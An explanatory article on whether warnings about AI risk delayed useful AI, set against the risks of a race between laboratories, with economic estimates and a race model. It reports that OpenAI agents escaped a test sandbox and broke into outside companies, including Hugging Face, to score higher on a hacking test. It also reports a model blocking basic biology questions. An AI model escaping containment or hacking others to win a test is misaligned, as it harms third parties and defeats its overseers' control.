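# Did Warnings About AI Risk Slow Useful AI? The Costs of Delay and of Acceleration

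## What the dispute is about

The dispute is about the timing of artificial intelligence (AI). Some people believe that warnings of disaster delayed the public release of useful systems. Others believe that dangerous systems arrived too soon because companies raced each other to build them. Either mistake would harm people. A patient might die a year before the cure for her disease arrives, or people might suffer because a company had no time to test its system. Specialists have argued about this for about twenty years, and it became a public dispute in 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies began to ask for a slower pace.

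### Who gave the warnings

Most of the warnings came from the AI risk community, a loose, changing group of researchers, funders, writers and campaigners who warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded an institute in 2000 to build superhuman AI, and within a few years redirected it to making such a system safe. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote about the same danger from the early 2000s and brought it to a wide readership in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. Their central argument is that a machine far more capable than people, with a goal even slightly different from the one its makers meant, would have reason to resist correction and gather resources, and people might not get a second chance to get it right.

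For years this community was small. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 62-page record of a strategy debate in October 2013 between Yudkowsky, Dario Amodei and a few others. Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, did not work in technology at the time. By 2017 he was at OpenAI, and he told an interviewer that he feared an "arms race" in which companies would compete to be first and neglect safety. People in the community were therefore worried about a race almost as early as they were worried about AI itself, and some of them later founded AI laboratories.

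The warnings reached the general public in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk and others, asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A temporary stop to training or releasing some class of models is called a pause. According to the text reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the inventors of modern machine learning, signed it. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too, so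 many of the people warning about AI were now also building frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

It is easier to establish how far the fear extends beyond the community than whether it is justified. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. He is a partisan in the dispute, and the survey measures researchers' beliefs rather than the actual risk. Steven Pinker, who has doubted such scenarios in print since 2018, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) and openly disbelieves the forecasts of extinction.

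### The calls to slow down in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They did it to score higher on a test of hacking skill, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Late that month, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter's page lists 1,171 names, and US congressman Josh Gottheimer put the count at more than 1,300 a week later in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

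The employees wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country can risk slowing down alone. They therefore asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing all frontier AI development at once. Axios compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing ahead no matter what the others do, although all would prefer that everyone held back.

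The letter asked for a way to slow AI development, but its signatories disagreed about whether to use it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment on the letter that survival requires coordination to slow the race. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. A signature on the letter is therefore poor evidence that someone wanted slower AI in July 2026.

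Amodei went further on September 12. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for slower capability gains now, and gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of misaligned agents would attempt. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet. Pacing, in his use, means deliberately slowing capability gains without stopping them. He proposed three steps:

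1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that somebody can verify its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

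He also explained why he had thought the 2023 pause made little sense. The models of that year were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, so he did not see what anyone would do with the extra time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His case for pacing thus depends on a month of safety research lowering the probability of catastrophe more now than it did in 2023. His father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later, and he writes in one essay both that failing to build AI would deprive humanity of such cures and that building it too fast is reckless.

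His rivals quickly voiced support. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected their replies. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward, though it still had details to settle. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the proposals but also wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster and more widely.

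Those who refused gave several reasons, and not all of them were objections to slowness. President Donald Trump cited China, telling reporters that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He did not reject all oversight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel dated November, Amodei (2026) credits a later White House accord with advocating steps similar to his evaluators. Beijing also refused. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and Chinese officials called this fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

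Others distrusted the people giving the warnings. The investor David Sacks said that companies afraid of superintelligence could simply agree not to build it, and that demanding a regulatory framework first would look like blackmail. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, thought a cartel was forming. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train the laboratories' models, had suggested days before the essay that the laboratories were stirring up fear to sell security products. He later called fears of extinction a "distraction" with no grounding in science (Ruberry 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes the worst outcomes more likely, but objected to letting the industry, and especially the company that was winning, police itself.

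Alexander answers the charge of bad faith by noting that Amodei said the same things before he had a company to promote. That is good evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't address Gomez's complaint that the rules Amodei wants would also protect Anthropic from competitors. Amodei could be right or wrong about the costs whatever his motives.

### Four claims about what the warnings did

"The doomers slowed AI down" can mean at least four things. The warnings may have slowed capability development, which is the work of producing more capable models. They may have slowed deployment, which is making a trained model available to users. They may have slowed diffusion, which is the spread of a deployed technology into daily work, medicine and production. Or they may have changed only people's opinions.

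Suppose a laboratory builds a general model that can find early tumours on scans better than radiologists. Without any warnings about AI risk, the laboratory takes 12 months to develop the model and 2 months to test it before release, and another 24 months pass before half of all hospitals use it. The table shows how many months each stage takes under each of the four claims. All the figures are invented.

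| Effect of the warnings | Development | Testing before release | Spread to half of hospitals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 12 | 2 | 24 | 38 |
| Slower capability development | 15 | 2 | 24 | 41 |
| Slower deployment | 12 | 5 | 24 | 41 |
| Slower diffusion | 12 | 2 | 27 | 41 |
| Changed opinion only | 12 | 2 | 24 | 38 |

Warnings about AI risk could delay hospitals' use of a new model at three stages. If they slowed only development, frightened directors at the laboratory delayed the training run by three months, and everything afterwards went at its usual speed. If they slowed only deployment, the model was ready on time but the company delayed its release. If they slowed only diffusion, the company released the model on schedule but nervous hospital boards took longer to buy it. If they changed only public opinion, more people tell pollsters that they fear AI, but hospitals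 get the model on the same day as they would have anyway. Opinion could still cause delays later, since frightened voters may elect people who pass laws restricting AI.

Patients wait three extra months in each of the middle three rows, but the three delays may have different benefits. Only slower development postpones the model's creation. Holding back a finished model protects the public from users who would misuse it, but gives much less protection against an accident inside the laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a laboratory. The Decoder reports that it happened during an internal evaluation, and that one of the models involved was a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

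Simple addition can also overstate the loss. A hospital that cannot buy the model until its next budget year loses nothing if training finishes three months late.

Some participants in the September quarrel already distinguish between slowing AI development and slowing its deployment. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk supported the call but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would slow deployment without slowing development. Nadella wants nearly the reverse, with more careful frontier development and faster diffusion, so "slow AI" does not accurately describe either man's position.

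### Two costs, and the worlds nobody saw

The cost of delay is the benefits lost because an AI system arrives later than it otherwise would have. The cost of acceleration is the expected harm added because a system arrives sooner, or with less safety work, than it otherwise would have. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If acceleration raised the probability of a catastrophe from 5% to 6%, the cost of acceleration would be one hundredth of the harm the catastrophe would cause, whether or not it ever happened.

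Both definitions turn on the word "otherwise". Each cost is a difference between the world as it went and a counterfactual, what would have happened without the cause in question:

- cost of delay from the warnings = benefits in a world without the warnings − benefits in the actual world
- cost of acceleration from the race = expected harm in the actual world − expected harm in a world without the race

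Nobody has observed either of the counterfactual worlds, but researchers have some data for estimating the cost of delay, because they can begin to measure the benefits AI has brought so far. They have no such data for the cost of acceleration. No catastrophe has happened, but that is compatible with a risk of 1% and with a risk of 20%, so even the expected harm in the actual world is a matter of judgement.

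In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic set out to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist, and he believes its record supports the strategy. He also concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Whether Anthropic has lowered the overall risk is hard to check, because the answer depends on how fast and how carefully OpenAI and Google would have developed AI without it.

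The two formulas also remove different things. Without the warnings there may still be a race, for profit or for national advantage, and without the race there may still be warnings. Harm done by the race is not necessarily harm the warnings would have prevented, because either one could have raised both costs. A warning that makes a hospital board hesitate adds to the cost of delay, but it may also add to the cost of acceleration by persuading an investor that AI is the most powerful technology of the century and worth investing in. A race that leaves less time for testing adds to the cost of acceleration, but it also delays useful systems if it produces an accident that leads a company to halt its own training, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. Either could also have lowered a cost, since competition may have brought good medical tools forward and fear may have prevented accidents that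 nobody will ever hear of. So showing that one side did great harm doesn't show that the other did none.

People take three positions on the harm done by delay and by acceleration. Critics of caution argue that warnings about AI risk kept useful AI from people who needed it, which led to deaths and lost wealth. Critics of the race between AI laboratories argue that their competition for compute, the computing power used in training, made catastrophe more likely. Others argue that the warnings drew talent and money into AI, and so helped start the race that the people giving them feared.

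## The view that caution withheld useful AI, and what a month of delay is worth

The best-known statement of this view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023 by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been built, "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). He thought medicine was in the Stone Age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and he expected AI to fix many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that he would have had a powerful argument if he had stopped there. He also listed the ideas he blamed for turning society against technology, which included tech ethics, sustainability and risk management as well as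 existential risk.

Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, sometimes speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people who die because a treatment came late. Nobody mourns them as victims of delay because nobody can identify them. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, explained the argument on a Center for Humane Technology podcast. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, so if AI can cure it, anyone who slows AI down is in effect letting people die. Harris doubts that AI can cure cancer.

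The calls for pacing in September 2026 revived the argument. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026) complained that politicians use the same word for software that flags a spot on a lung scan and for frontier models that can mount cyberattacks. It predicted that fear of the frontier models would scare patients, hospitals and investors away from the medical software, and that patients would suffer from late diagnoses. Most opponents of pacing that month had other objections. The investor Michael Burry thought the leading companies wanted to hold back competitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. NDTV's *The AI Revolution*, an opinion piece from India, doubted that any country could stop while its rivals continued.

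The argument is strongest when it uses a forecast from someone who favors slowing down. On the day he called for pacing, Amodei also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years (Attack of the Fanboy, *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*). Cancer kills roughly 600,000 Americans a year, a figure the policy adviser Joel Thayer cites in Townhall. If a slowdown postpones a complete cure by one month, about 50,000 Americans die who would otherwise have lived.

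For the warnings to have cost lives on balance, four things must be true:

1. The warnings delayed an AI system.
2. The system would have helped people during the time lost.
3. Nothing else would have given them the same help.
4. The loss was greater than any safety the delay bought.

Whether the warnings delayed anything is a historical question, and the value of the added safety depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers have better evidence on how much AI helps people and what people do when they cannot get it, though nearly all of that evidence comes from existing systems.

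Critics immediately replied that Andreessen was arguing against a position nobody held. In Fortune (2023), a commentator asked whether anyone seriously wanted slower AI in science and medicine, and 404 Media called his opponent a straw man. They were partly right, since the 2023 pause letter concerned only new frontier models. But frontier models are general tools, so delaying them also delays their medical uses. Townhall's article mentions a September 2026 OpenAI case study in which researchers used a general-purpose frontier model to look for new antibiotics.

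### What chatbots are worth to their users

Economists have measured the benefit of current AI in dollars as consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so sales figures leave out most of the value they get. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for one month in exchange for money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

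The share of people who refused at each price gave the researchers a demand curve. The area under that curve, up to $500, is the average sum a user would need before giving up the tools. In March 2026, with 1,908 usable answers, it came to $124.50 a month. The researchers then multiplied:

$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months = $172.3 billion a year

The same method gave $98 per user and $116 billion a year in July 2025. Collis had earlier calculated $97 billion for 2024. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates the series, gives $183 billion for July 2026.

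Users vary widely around this average. The median user in March 2026 would have accepted about $11 to give up every chatbot for a month, and in a small survey in December 2024 the median was 52 cents. But 12% of users in 2026 refused even $500. Most of the value therefore goes to a minority of heavy users, and the total for them is probably too low because the method caps each person's loss at $500 a month.

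Other weaknesses could push the estimate either way. People answered a hypothetical question, and they may not behave as they said they would. People can also put some tasks off for a month, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that a year of access might be worth more than twelve times as much. On the other hand, part of the $124.50 may be compensation for falling behind colleagues who keep their chatbots, which would not happen if everyone lost access together. The estimate also leaves out companies' profits, any harm the tools do, and any effect on the pace of scientific discovery, which is where Andreessen expects most of the saved lives to come from.

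### Whether AI has saved patients

Clinical trials provide evidence closer to Andreessen's claim. In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women at routine breast screening to two groups. Radiologists read one group's scans in the standard way. For the other group, an AI program first sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds because the screening missed them or they grew quickly.

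The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening caught about 81% of cancers in the AI group and 74% in the other group, and the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the other. Chance could explain the gap in interval cancers, the trial set out only to show that AI-supported reading was no worse, and it did not measure deaths. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* therefore overstated the result when it called this the first time that AI had improved the outcomes of patients with breast cancer. The trial does show that the program lets fewer radiologists do the same work at least as well, which matters a lot in places with too few of them.

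Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tested a tool that uses a general language model to read a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of likely mistakes. Robert Korom and colleagues, from Penda and OpenAI, reported the results in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, according to independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say later that they felt better. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, but the reduction in errors is large enough to take seriously.

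Catching an error or predicting an illness doesn't always save a life. In the United States, a company now sells a $249 AI test that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from one mammogram. *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction, will that improve* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes the physician Kenny Lin, who points out that drugs for women at high risk reduced diagnoses of breast cancer in trials but not deaths from it. A more accurate test might only add to the cost of care.

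The trials therefore support a moderate version of the claim that the delayed system would have helped. AI already improves some kinds of care, but no trial has yet measured lives saved on the scale Andreessen had in mind. Neither MASAI nor Penda used a frontier model. MASAI's program only reads mammograms, and Penda's tool ran on GPT-4o, which was more than a year old when the results came out, so a halt to training more powerful systems would have left both in use.

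The same applies to most of the evidence in Townhall's article. It counts 1,614 medical devices with AI that the US regulator had authorized by June 2026, all of which already exist. It also cites an estimate that wider use of AI could save American healthcare $200 billion to $360 billion a year. Nikhil Sahni and colleagues made that estimate in 2023, counting only uses of technology that existed at the time. Any of those savings not achieved by 2026 are missing because hospitals have been slow to adopt the technology. Frightening talk about frontier AI could make hospitals slower still, but the article offers no evidence that it does, and in a survey the article cites, the share of American physicians who see advantages in AI for patient care rose from 65% to 76% over a few years of loud warnings.

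### Cars that are safer than their drivers

Delaying a machine until it is safer can lead to more deaths, and self-driving cars are the clearest example. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared two policies. One allows self-driving cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves simulated hundreds of possible futures, varying how fast people bought the cars and how fast the cars improved. In nearly all of them, the earlier introduction saved more lives in the long run, and in some it saved more than half a million.

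At the time, hardly any cars drove without a person at the wheel. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has since run robotaxis long enough to produce crash data. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human drivers' record in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Deaths were too rare to compare separately.

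Suppose the 85% reduction also applied to deaths, and on every road in the country. About 40,000 Americans die in crashes each year. If such cars drove 1% of all miles, they would save about 340 lives a year, so a three-month delay would mean about 85 more deaths. If they drove half of all miles, the same delay would mean about 4,250 more. The cars are equally safe in both cases, so the number of lives lost to a delay depends heavily on how many cars a company can build and how many cities admit them.

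The argument for speed works well for self-driving cars, because human drivers already kill people every day, and a bad self-driving car kills only a few people at a time, which gives its makers a chance to correct it. Kalra and Groves could count the deaths caused by both. Their conclusion doesn't apply to a system that might fail just once and irreversibly, which is the failure the AI risk community fears.

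### What people did when ChatGPT disappeared

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The authority acted out of concern for privacy, not fear of extinction, but the ban gave researchers a rare chance to study the effects of suddenly losing a useful AI system.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the work of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They reported that in the first two business days of the ban, Italian programmers' output fell by about half relative to that of programmers elsewhere in Europe, and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians had turned to tools for getting around the block, such as virtual private networks,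 which hide the country a user connects from.

Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 programmers, and its findings are less alarming. After the ban, experienced Italian programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones produced more and better code in the short term. The headline figure of a 50% loss should therefore not be used to estimate the loss from a month without AI. The ban was also a poor test of a month without ChatGPT because many people kept using it.

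Italians could get around the ban because ChatGPT still ran on servers abroad. But during a pause in training, the new model doesn't exist anywhere, so people have to use the previous one. How much they lose depends on how much better the new model would have been.

### Three months, with and without the existing models

In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez begins her case for a slowdown by arguing that companies could stop building more powerful AI tomorrow and everyone could keep using today's chatbots. She writes that many people instead imagine somebody unplugging ChatGPT. The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the difference between losing today's chatbots and delaying more powerful ones.

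If a three-month delay took away every chatbot, users would lose a quarter of the annual benefit, or $43.1 billion, based on the March 2026 figures of $124.50 a month per user and 115.33 million users.

If existing models stay available, users lose only what the next model would have added. Nobody has measured that, but the surveys provide a basis for a generous guess. The average value per user rose by $26.50 a month between July 2025 and March 2026. The guess assumes that better models caused the whole rise, though some of it surely came from people learning to use the tools. It also assumes that the next model would immediately add the same amount again. A three-month delay would then cost $26.50 × 115.33 million users × 3 months, or $9.2 billion.

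| What the three-month delay withholds | Loss per user per month | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| All chatbots | $124.50 | $43.1 billion |
| A new model that adds as much value as the whole rise from July 2025 to March 2026 | $26.50 | $9.2 billion |
| A new model that users value no more than the old ones | $0 | $0 |

The bottom row is plausible. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that between March and July 2026 the total benefit grew only because more people used the tools, and that the value per user fell slightly. Companies released better models during those months, so ordinary users may not notice much of what a frontier model adds.

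By this measure, a pause in frontier training would cost American consumers about a fifth as much as a ban, and perhaps much less. Each user would still lose up to $80 over the three months. The calculation doesn't include the effects on patients or scientific research, where a new model could matter far more than it does for drafting an email.

### Slow adoption as an objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this kind of loss is usually small because people take so long to put new technology to use. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting those applications, and expect each to move at its own speed. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* summarizes their evidence that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a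 program from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases in a real hospital.

Business surveys support the same conclusion. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a finding that 88% of organizations used AI somewhere in 2025, but in almost every business function, fewer than 10% used agents. Generative AI accounted for 5.7% of American working hours by August of that year. The article also cites a randomized study in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, but companies have since replaced those tools with much better ones, so that result is no guide to 2026. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier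 AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". According to Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption*, Amodei similarly suggested at a 2026 summit in India that AI's economic effect could still become much greater even if AI never advanced beyond its current level.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus explains in *F Cancer* why a better algorithm would not be enough in medicine, drawing on an essay by the physician Emilia Javorsky. New antibiotics earn little because doctors must use them sparingly to prevent resistance. Companies drop promising drugs when the patent has too few years left to repay the cost of trials. Many compounds that work in animals turn out to be unsafe in people. Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, so she has a side in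 this dispute. Marcus agrees with her about the obstacles but thinks she underrates how much a better algorithm would help.

A slow process doesn't in itself shorten a delay, so the objection is weaker than it looks. If a drug needs ten years of trials and AI finds it three months late, patients still get it three months late, unless the drug would have had to wait anyway. Where promising compounds already queue for trials, a model that finds more of them lengthens the queue without curing anyone sooner. Nobody has worked out how common such queues are across medicine, though the number of deaths caused by delay depends on it.

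Some discoveries also require very few people to use AI. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts with claimed answers to 377 open questions in mathematics, while the columnist's own bank still had no chatbot that could sort out a failed transfer. If mathematicians confirm the results, a frontier model will have produced them without banks or hospitals changing how they work. A model could also find a drug candidate this way, though the drug would still have to wait for trials. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect small losses from delay in office work, but a weaker reason to expect them in basic research.

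Thayer wants AI to help cure disease while frontier development slows. He wants the government to get each frontier company to devote at least 75% of its computing power to serving users and researchers. He cites an estimate that they now use less than 40% that way, and says that most of the rest goes towards AI that builds its own successors. Under his plan, more patients and scientists could use AI even as capability development slowed. But his evidence that AI is ready to cure disease includes mathematical results from unreleased systems, which came from the kind of development he would cut back.

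### Why a short delay might grow

In the worked example, the delay lasts three months and does not affect when the next model arrives. Accelerationists reject this assumption because each generation of models helps to build the next, so one late model can delay all the later ones.

In the survey, the average monthly value users placed on chatbots rose by about $3.30 each month between July 2025 and March 2026. If it kept rising at that rate and every later model came three months late, each user would be about $10 a month worse off than without the delay. For 115 million users, that is nearly $14 billion a year for as long as the lag lasts. After a little over three years, the total loss would exceed the $43 billion cost of switching off every chatbot for three months. The annual loss would grow if AI improved at an accelerating rate, and it would end if laboratories caught up, for instance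 by using chips that had piled up during the pause.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) fears that a pause would do more than delay AI. In this view, only two forces drive AI forward, Moore's law (the steady long-run growth in the number of components on a chip) and ever larger investment. Investment depends on momentum and market mood. A pause would break that momentum and probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little money and little progress. The author considers never building superintelligence worse than running a moderate risk of extinction.

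Three weeks earlier, Katja Grace had called this kind of fear "kind of crazy" in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, compares it to a person on fire refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people will not forget about it.

History partly supports each of them. AI went through two such winters, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, and funding recovered both times, but only after years. But those winters began because funders were disappointed in the technology, whereas companies that paused in 2026 would still have products that more than 100 million Americans use. A full stop also seems more likely to cause an AI winter than pacing would.

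Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, by contrast expects slower development to bring faster progress overall: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which offers some support for his view.

### Whether withholding a cure is a harm

Andreessen's word "murder" raises the moral question of whether delaying something that would save lives is as bad as killing, which no measurement can settle. A factory that leaks poison into a river harms the people downstream. A chemist who retires a year before she would have found the antidote doesn't harm them in the same way, even if just as many die, and few people would blame her as most would blame the factory.

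A company that chooses to train its models more slowly is like the chemist. A government that forbids the company to train them is more like a man who blocks the door of an operating theatre, and many people would say he harms the patient inside. Someone who only writes that AI is dangerous does neither, and is responsible at most for whether the advice was honest and careful. The charge of killing therefore fits a legal ban far better than a warning, and it fits the ban only if the danger was too small to justify it.

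This distinction affects who deserves blame but not how many people die, and anyone choosing a policy has to consider the deaths too. Bostrom, in a model he published in 2026, and the writer Matthew Barnett have both tried to weigh deaths from waiting directly against the risk of catastrophe. Economists have studied slow drug approval and abandoned nuclear plants in a similar way.

Some of the people who stand to lose most from a delay want one anyway. Emma Pierson, a professor who works on AI and was mentored by Amodei as a student, writes in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* that she hopes for delays to more powerful AI. She carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson is 35 and has recently had her ovaries removed.

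One of her reasons is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI learns best where it can experiment without limit, as in chess, and nobody can experiment that way on patients. She also thinks doctors and drug companies have yet to make full use of the AI they have, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. She would support more powerful AI if a cure were its only result, but she thinks society is unprepared for the other results. Another patient could share all her fears about AI and still choose differently, especially one who already has cancer and might not live through a delay.

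Pierson's main example of unpreparedness is the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic feared that people might use the model to develop biological weapons, so at first it blocked the model from answering most basic biology questions. This made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker models. Within days the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down altogether. Pierson concludes that institutions cannot yet cope with models that arrive this fast. Andreessen could cite the same episode as a case of caution keeping a useful tool from cancer researchers, although they could still use the older models.

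## The view that the race for compute raised the risk

Critics of the race between laboratories think the companies moved too fast. A company that trains frontier models has to divide its money, chips and staff between making the next model more capable and checking whether it is safe. Another month of testing costs the company a month of sales. If a rival releases a better model in that month, the company may also lose customers, investors and researchers for good. It bears all of these losses itself, while the added safety also protects its rivals and everyone else. Each company therefore has reason to test less than the companies would if they could decide together.

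Buying compute adds to the pressure because a company has to commit years ahead. It owes the money whether or not its next model passes the tests, and it needs impressive releases to earn that money or raise it from investors.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also leave less time and fewer resources for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that work. Officials might then accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seemed worse.

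Rodriguez thinks competitive pressure will grow as AI takes over AI research. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. If a competitor's AI could do all the research, with thousands of copies working around the clock, the same pause might let that competitor gain several months. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. Companies may therefore become less willing to pause as their systems become harder to control.

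### A race between two laboratories

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the basic argument into a small mathematical model. Each laboratory has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a laboratory down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the laboratory with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

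A laboratory values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the two laboratories. If *e* is 1, the laboratory thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two laboratories, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither laboratory knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, so each wins half the time. One of them considers lowering its safety to 0.79:

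- Its chance of winning rises by about 1 percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008.
- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now 1 percentage point more likely, so it loses 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

The gain is larger, so it cuts safety. Its rival reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

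0.01 × *s* = 0.01 × 0.5, so *s* = 0.5

At that point neither laboratory can do better by changing only its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50%. Each laboratory still wins half the time, as it would if both were completely safe, so cutting safety has given neither an advantage. Each one's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

With *n* laboratories, the equilibrium safety level is *µ* / (*e* × *n*), capped at 1. The table shows what happens when one feature of the example changes.

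| Situation | Safety level of the winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories, as above | 0.5 | 50% |
| Three laboratories | 0.33 | 67% |
| Five laboratories | 0.2 | 80% |
| Two laboratories, half the enmity | 1 | 0% |
| Two laboratories, capability matters twice as much (*µ* = 2) | 1 | 0% |
| Two laboratories that know each other's capability | 0.33 on average | 67% |

The last row surprised Armstrong and colleagues. If a laboratory that knows it is 0.3 ahead kept its safety at 0.8, the other could win by lowering its safety to just under 0.5, and would do so because it gets nothing from losing. The leader is certain to win only if its safety is 0.3 or less. The average gap between two such laboratories is a third, so the average safety level is also a third.

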